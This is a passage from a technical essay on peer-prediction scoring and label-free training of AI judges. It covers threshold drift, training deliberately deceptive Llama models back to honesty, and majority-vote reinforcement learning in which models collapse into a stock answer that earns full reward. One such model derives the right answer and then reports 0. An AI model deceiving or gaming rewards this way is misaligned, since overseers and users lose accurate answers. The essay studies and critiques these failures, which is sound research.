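The theory usually assumes that all raters have the same threshold, but AI judges' thresholds vary widely. Of the 21 models whose threshold Dong and colleagues could measure well, 18 said yes less often than the evidence warranted. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds on opposite sides of the neutral point, at 2.18 and −1.10 on the evidence scale. Four models were reluctant to say yes mostly because they preferred the word "no". When the researchers reversed the question, so that "no" meant that the tool would help, these models recommended the tool too readily.

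Thresholds still drift when they differ from rater to rater. Suppose the raters' thresholds in the running example have an average of t and a standard deviation of 1. A rater doesn't know which threshold her peer uses, so the spread acts as extra noise for her. Under plain agreement payments, her best threshold is still 2t. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the spread lowers it from 0.27t to 0.17t, so thresholds drift to the median slightly faster.

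Differences between raters create a further problem when there are more than two grades. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) describes a course in which some students grade accurately, "extremal" ones give only A or E, and "contrarian" ones give bad grades to good essays and good grades to bad ones. It cites a proof that if raters differ like this and report only their signals, no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for all of them unless the designer knows how their signals are distributed.

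Agarwal and colleagues learn the differences between raters from their reports on many items. Correlated Agreement already pays for pairs of grades that occur together more often than chance. Agarwal and colleagues estimate these pairs separately for different kinds of rater, so an A from an extremal student can count as a match for a B from an accurate one, or for an E from a contrarian. Doing this for every pair of students would take too much data, so they group students who grade alike and compare the groups. This keeps the number of reports needed proportional to the number of students. On eight real datasets, a few groups were enough to keep the error from grouping small.

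This method still assumes that the possible signals are the same as the possible reports. An extremal student may perceive essays as everyone else does but give an A to anything above average. The mechanism can't distinguish her from a student who sees only excellent and terrible essays. It would estimate what her grades mean and pay her accordingly. This helps an operator combine grades from many people, but gives her no reason to return to the announced scale.

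Burrell (2023), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms*, studied the same tension with simulated courses and four semesters of real peer grading. To test measurement integrity, Burrell compared students' ranking by payment with their ranking by accuracy, measured as the average squared distance between the grades they gave and the true scores. Burrell also tested how many places a student could gain by reporting strategically, such as by merging several grades into one.

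Payment rules that were better at identifying accurate graders tended to be easier to exploit. This was especially clear for rules that use a statistical model of grading. Correcting for each student's estimated bias made these rules much harder to exploit but worse at identifying accurate graders. This makes sense if we think of bias as a shifted threshold, because correcting for the shift removes both the reward for shifting strategically and the penalty for being too harsh or too generous. Burrell also found that a rule's theoretical guarantee was only a rough guide to how well it resisted manipulation in these tests.

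### When a score becomes an incentive

People can notice which reports pay more and change what they report, but a language model with fixed weights can't. If an operator calculates peer scores for such a model but does nothing with them, the model will keep its threshold whether or not that threshold is an equilibrium. Describing the payment rule in the prompt might change the model's verdicts, as might any other change to the prompt.

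Scores matter when an operator uses them to choose between models. Suppose a panel flags items at 2.33, as instructed, and the operator wants to add the candidate with the highest score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. A candidate that also flags at 2.33 scores 0.019 per item, while an equally perceptive one that flags half of all items scores 0.038, so the operator picks the second. If he repeats this as he replaces the other judges, the panel's threshold moves although no model has changed. DeShong and colleagues screened judges by their agreement with two commercial models, which created similar selection pressure, though they selected only once and used a different measure.

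Training on the score creates the incentive more directly. Each reinforcement learning update moves the model slightly towards verdicts that scored well, much as the adjustment process assumes. The model doesn't have to understand how the score is computed, although one that did could try to work out what its peer would say, or which trivial feature both would notice. If all the judges are copies of the model in training, each update also moves all their thresholds at once.

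Training can move a model's threshold for saying yes. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of four models to make them more likely to say yes, then trained the original models to imitate the altered versions. The threshold moved, with no significant change in sensitivity. In Laubrock's training study, adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations improved a model's verdicts on newspaper and textbook passages. It also made the model rank chat messages in the wrong order, because the features that mark AI-written news differ from those that mark AI-written chat. Even a small training signal can therefore change both which evidence a model uses and how much of it the model requires, though neither study trained models on peer scores.

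## Language models scored and trained on each other's answers

Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction as a training reward. They had several language models answer the same questions and, without using the correct answers, scored each answer by how well it helped an additional model predict the other answers. They then trained a model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

Each round has three roles. The *source* is the model whose answer is up for scoring, and the *target* is another model that answered the same question. The *expert*, which can be much smaller than either, estimates how likely the target was to give exactly the answer it gave. It does this once without the source's answer and once after reading it. The source earns

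log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer doubles the probability of the target's answer, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. Its score is negative if its answer lowers that probability. The models swap roles until each has been the source for every target.

A language model can supply these probabilities even for long texts, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The expert's prompt presents the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob, includes their answers to three earlier questions, and ends with a request for Bob's answer to a fourth.

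### What the two theorems assume

In the first theorem, each participant's private signal is its *personal answer*. The set of possible answers must be finite, but it can include all texts of up to about a thousand characters. Participants and experts share a prior over everyone's personal answers, and the experts earn a logarithmic score for their forecasts. Under these assumptions, it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for participants to give their personal answers and for experts to state their real probabilities. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff.

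The proof resembles the one Miller and colleagues gave for the original method. An honest answer leads the expert to the correct forecast given what the source knows, while a dishonest answer leads the expert to the forecast for a different answer. The average loss from dishonesty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a measure of distance that is never negative.

This proof assumes an expert that knows the joint distribution of everyone's answers. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that the expert can be weak, and it often is in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover a weak expert.

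Their second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and experts now draw their priors independently from one population of possible priors. With n participants and m experts, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here ε is the most a participant can gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one answer can be evidence about another, and L₀ limits how much an answer's probability can differ between two priors.

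The bound is far too loose for rare flags. In one of the paper's examples, the assumption holds because everybody gives every option a probability of at least 1%, which allows I₀ and L₀ to be about 4.6 each. In the running example, honest raters who flag 5% of items earn only 0.012 per verdict on average. To bring ε down to 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 100,000 participants and as many experts, and a gain of 0.01 would still be most of the honest payment. The real requirement may be higher, because the proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, where the required numbers usually grow with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. Fewer could be enough in practice, since this is a worst-case bound. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

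### Undoing deceptive training

The four participants were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers told one of them to answer deceptively. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and all required free-text answers.

Qiu and colleagues first made a copy of the 8B model dishonest by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. It also worked better than training on pairs chosen by having a model grade the answers directly, even when the grading model had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models.

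The result is encouraging, but three of the four participants were honest, so a score that simply favoured the majority would also have ranked the deceptive answers low. Qiu and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the scoring with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. They found similar trends. They also tested a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. These checks covered only the scores, not what happens when a model trains on them.

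The comparison with model judges depends heavily on size. Direct judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. When the expert was large, the order reversed. The table gives each method's correlation with whether an answer was correct, for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

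| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The low values can't be mainly due to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label, which is the explanation Qiu and colleagues give. If half of the answers were right, a normally distributed score that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the label. The comparison also can't explain the negative correlation with the 7B expert, where answers with higher scores were more often wrong.

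Averages over whole subjects look better in some subjects. The correlation between mean score and mean accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Why an ideal expert would see a tie

The authors' explanation is that a well-informed source can teach the expert to predict a less informed target, but not the other way round. This is wrong if the expert's probabilities are correct. The score then equals

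log [ Pr(both answers) / (Pr(source's answer) · Pr(target's answer)) ]

which stays the same when the source and target swap places. In a contest between two participants, an ideal expert would therefore give them equal scores on every question, even if one was honest and the other was lying.

Honest and deceptive models didn't tie in the experiments. Qiu and colleagues tried 36 pairings of an expert with an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, and on clearly more than half in all but two pairings. Some of this difference may arise because the main algorithm, as printed, also scores each participant against itself, a case the proofs leave out. Any difference this doesn't explain must come from the way a real language model departs from the ideal expert. The honest copy's advantage may be useful, but the theorem doesn't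 guarantee that it will continue with another expert.

With more than two participants, an ideal expert can rank them, favouring those whose answers have most in common with the rest. This fits the results when the number of liars varied. With a 7B expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. A 0.36B expert usually still favoured honesty, with mixed results when three of the four lied. Even then, a single participant who switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its own score. The theorem is about that kind of switch, so an incentive to be honest can exist even when the scores rank liars above honest participants.

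### The second term doesn't help with thresholds

Suppose now that the participants can answer only H or L. The second term of the score, log Pr(target's answer), depends on the target's verdict but not on the source's, provided the source and target are different models, as in the proofs. Whatever the target reports, subtracting this term changes the source's score by the same amount for H as for L, so it doesn't affect which report is better.

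The remaining part of the score is the original method's logarithmic payment, so the score has the same threshold problem. In the 5% example, that payment's cut-off belief was 12%, well below the marginal rater's 17%, so raters just below the threshold do better by flagging.

What happens next depends on whether the expert learns, which the paper doesn't examine. Suppose first that its forecasts stay as they were when everyone used a threshold of 2.33. The payment table is then fixed, and there is an unstable equilibrium at a threshold of 2.92. The crowd starts below that, so its threshold falls. If a tenth of the raters switch to their best response in each round, the crowd flags about half of all items after 17 rounds and eventually flags everything.

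If the expert keeps adjusting to the crowd's behavior, as the theorem assumes, the cut-off moves too. It stays below the marginal rater's belief as long as the threshold is positive. At a threshold of 1, for example, the cut-off is 30% and the belief is 34%. Raters then drift to the median, as they do when the payment subtracts chance agreement, but more slowly. They flag about 10% of items after ten rounds and 16% after twenty.

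The expert in the experiments falls between these cases. Its weights don't change, but the three earlier questions in its prompt give it a little information about how the participants currently answer.

The term does matter for comparing models, because some targets are easy to predict whatever the source wrote. Subtracting log Pr(target's answer) avoids giving the source credit for that. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of score for free-text reviews. They explain this choice by saying that rewarding accurate prediction of the peer is enough to create the incentive, and that they use the gain in accuracy for evaluation.

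### Do free-text answers avoid the problem?

Free-text answers avoid the problem with yes-or-no verdicts to some extent. A judge who can write "probably harmless, but the last line could be read as a threat" doesn't have to reduce her evidence to yes or no. If her text conveys her whole signal, the expert can make the forecast that matches her belief, and the original proof of truthfulness applies again.

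However, the final verdict then has no effect on the score, because an expert that knows how strong the evidence is makes the same forecast whether the text ends with "flag" or "pass". The judge has no reason to move her threshold, but also no reason to keep it at 2.33 or to return there if it drifts. An operator would do better to ignore the verdict, read the strength of the evidence from the text, and set the threshold himself.

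This depends on an expert that can distinguish phrases like "probably harmless" and "harmless". If the expert is a very small model that can't, the final word still carries information, and some of the incentive to shift the threshold returns.

The verdict is also a tiny part of what the expert predicts. Qiu and colleagues say that reasoning makes up most of an answer and therefore dominates the score. A single word that the expert gave a 1% probability changes the logarithm by 4.6, while an honest verdict in the 5% example gains 0.012 on average. Noise of this size would slow any drift of the threshold, but it would also obscure the reward for an honest verdict. A model in training might gain more by copying the target's style than by judging the item better.

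Xu and colleagues try to remove such shortcuts. Their metric, GEM, first has a language model rewrite every review in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also shows the forecasting model the abstract of the reviewed paper, so that a review earns credit only for information that the abstract doesn't contain. The same method would work against raters who base their verdicts on an essay's first word, because an expert who also sees that word would learn nothing from those verdicts, and the raters would earn no credit. But the designer has to know which feature to show the expert.

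On about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals, GEM-S's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades for the reviews, slightly below the 0.54 that GPT-4o achieved by grading the reviews directly. However, GEM-S was harder to manipulate. Replacing human reviews of 300 conference papers with reviews that a model had written from the abstracts alone raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.72 standard deviations and lowered GEM-S's by 0.57. Padding the reviews with meaningless sentences raised GPT-4o's scores slightly but did not raise GEM-S's.

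The study uses free-text reviews, and nobody trained a model on the scores, so it doesn't test yes-or-no verdicts or how raters respond to incentives. Xu and colleagues also warn that the method needs some original human input. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, the method would unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score.

Rankings also avoid the need for a threshold. Gao and colleagues had six models rank one another's answers. On single questions, the rankings produced by the best voting rule had an average correlation of 0.37 with a human ranking, compared with 0.31 for the best individual judge. Agreement with people was strongest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing. The models received no reward for their rankings.

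### Yes-or-no verdicts under the determinant payment

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a judge who reads rich evidence and gives a yes-or-no verdict. One model answers a question, and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge whether the answer is correct. Kong's determinant mechanism scores the judges. An algorithm then shifts each judge's probabilities towards the verdicts that scored well, without changing the model's weights. The experiments repeat this ten times on batches of eight tasks.

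The majority verdict became considerably more accurate. The new method scored 87% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 71% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 78% and 60% for the best of four other methods. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The proof of truthfulness assumes that a judge's private signal is already either 0 or 1. The judges actually read whole answers, and the algorithm adjusts their probabilities, so the proof leaves out the step that turns a graded impression into a verdict. Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. But separate models often share errors, as the leaderboard comparisons showed.

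The proofs that the judges settle on honesty also assume that a judge's expected payment is *concave* near the honest strategy, meaning that it curves downwards. The determinant mechanism doesn't meet this assumption, because its average payment depends on the square of a judge's covariance with a peer, and a square curves upwards. The convergence proofs as written therefore don't apply, although honesty can still pay best because it lies at the edge of the possible strategies. Blind agreement is another equilibrium, so the honest one can be unique only if the judges start near it and stay there.

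The accuracy gains also don't fit a theory of truthful reporting well. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest judge improved from 57% to 86%, and all three judges ended within about one percentage point of each other. If that judge's first impression was its private signal, reporting it honestly would have kept its accuracy at 57%. It improved by moving towards verdicts that its peers also gave. This is useful when the peers are mostly right, but the judges were learning from each other rather than revealing what each had seen.

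### Training on the majority vote

Agreement is a simpler training reward. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), a model produces many answers to the same question, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. This is output agreement among copies of one model, except that each copy has to match the most common answer instead of a single peer's.

Majority-vote training often works well. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that it raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on average. Their own reward, which gives partial credit according to how strongly an answer agrees with the others, raised accuracy by 21.7 points. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can even do better than the majority vote that supervised it.

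Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the training for longer. They trained a 7B mathematics model using 32 answers per question and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. Peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that from training with correct answers. On the third and hardest, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every question.

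The final answers closely resemble blind agreement, and they earn the maximum reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an even clearer example. After 846 training steps, a 3B model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right result. Both answers earned full reward, even though, in peer prediction terms, the model had the right signal and reported something else.

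A rater in blind agreement can still judge an item if asked, but Shafayat and colleagues' model had lost that ability because its reasoning had turned into random text. The collapse was therefore partly damage to the model itself, which the theory of equilibria doesn't describe.

The theory also doesn't fully explain how the collapse begins. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one answer to every question is optimal under the majority reward. But so is agreeing on any answer to each question, including the correct one, and a single copy that answered 0 while the others answered 68.4 would earn nothing. The collapse may begin on questions so hard that the copies' answers are scattered. A stock answer could win the vote there with little support, and because all the copies share the same weights, the habit could spread to other questions. This would fit the earlier collapse on the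 hardest training set, but these experiments don't isolate the cause.

Models can also come to agree on wrong answers one question at a time, without blind agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, under idealised conditions, that majority rewards push a model towards the answer it already found most likely for each question. The answers still differ between questions and may be mostly right, but where the model's initial favourite is wrong, it becomes certain of that wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how a wrong consensus can reinforce itself until the correct answer disappears.

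Taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't help when each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. By its bound, a majority of 200 samples has a less than 2% chance of being wrong if each sample is right 60% of the time, but a more than 98% chance if each is right 40% of the time. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

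Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which subtracts matches with answers to other questions, would remove the reward for answering 0 every time. It wouldn't help when the copies favour the same wrong answer to a single question, because they agree for a reason specific to that question.

### Would a yes-or-no judge drift under majority rewards?

The experiments on collapse mostly use questions with many possible answers, but we can also apply the running example to a judge that gives only H or L. Suppose that the judge writes a rationale first and that the random variation between rationales corresponds to a rater's noise. If all the copies use the threshold τ, the majority of many samples flags an item when its shared component is above τ. A copy with evidence x estimates that component at x/2, so it should flag only if x is above 2τ.

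This is the same best response as with a single peer, so the judge's threshold drifts away from zero in the same way. Voting among many copies makes the majority's verdict more stable, but not the threshold.

If the judge answers without a rationale, however, all copies have the same evidence. The majority verdict follows the judge's log-odds, so the reward makes the judge more certain of the verdict it already favored on each item. If each item's verdict could change separately, the threshold would not move. In a real model, the same weights produce all the verdicts, so a long run of pass verdicts might still make the model more likely to pass borderline items.

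### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do ask for yes-or-no labels on rich text. Their method labels claims such as "this solution is correct" as true or false. A good set of labels is one in which the model can predict each label from the others. For labels y₁ to y_N on texts x₁ to x_N, the score is

Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled texts)

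The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks texts one at a time, gives each the label with the highest probability under the model, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

Peer prediction compares two raters' reports on one item, while this method compares one model's labels across many items. Both reward consistency without checking it against the truth, so both have a version of blind agreement. If every label is "true", each is easy to predict from the rest, and the score is close to its maximum of zero. If 5% of labels are "true", a model that predicted them from this rate alone would score −0.20 per label on average, so it would have to use the content of the texts to match the score from a constant label.

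Wen and colleagues therefore add logical constraints. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, the labels can't rank response A above B and also B above A. Without such constraints, the algorithm almost always gave every Alpaca claim the same label, though this rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

With the constraints, the results were impressive:

| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on other labels |
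|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

The authors also used labels from a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

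The method finds whichever distinction is most natural to the model, so it did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun. In a further test, models trained on the method's labels did better than models trained on correct labels to which the researchers had added the same number of random errors. This is probably because the method's mistakes followed the model's own understanding of the task. Such mistakes are much like the shared component in the normal model.

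The constraint for paired responses also sets the threshold in advance. If each pair appears in both orders and exactly one order can be right, half of the labels must be "true". Flagging 5% of posts has no such constraint, because a post can be harmful whether or not the next one is. A designer could instead ask which of two posts is worse, but that would give only a ranking, and the designer would still have to choose a threshold.

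*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats this algorithm, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as ways to make a model's behaviours jointly more likely, and argues that this *coherence* helps prevent overfitting. It also describes the full training process as semi-supervised, because coherence supplements labelled data.

### Rare cases

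Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy, partly because they contain about as many true claims as false ones. They tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands using unlabelled training data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They replaced Wen and colleagues' algorithm with one that needs less computation and labels the data repeatedly, each time using its previous labels as examples. They also tested several classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

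Each method's score was how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, no method that relied on unlabelled data exceeded 75%. A classifier trained on labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with a 70B model but only 67% with an 8B model. It never used the unbalanced data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it.

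The study also shows that a method can pick up a prominent feature instead of the intended one. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth.

This is the closest test to the problem of flagging the worst 5%, but it measures ranking, which doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging. A method could flag half of all sequences or none and get the same result.

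### Why the usual tests miss drift

None of these experiments measures whether training or peer scoring moves the threshold between yes and no. Chen and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Canavan and colleagues start from texts and yes-or-no questions, but report accuracy or ranking.

Drift in a judge's threshold can lower accuracy on the real queue but raise it on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad items. In the running example, an item counts as bad if its shared component is among the worst 5%. A judge who flags at 2.33 classifies 94% of items in the real queue correctly, and one whose threshold has drifted to the median classifies only 55% correctly. On the balanced test set, the first judge scores 68% and the second 75%.

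A researcher could test this directly with existing methods by training a judge on peer scores, using a queue in which about 5% of items deserve a flag. She would hold out a fixed set of items ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Every few training steps, she would record the share of items flagged and the point on that range where the judge switches from L to H. Repeating the training with a different announced threshold would show whether the switch point returns to the announced threshold or drifts to the median, or whether the judge ends in blind agreement.
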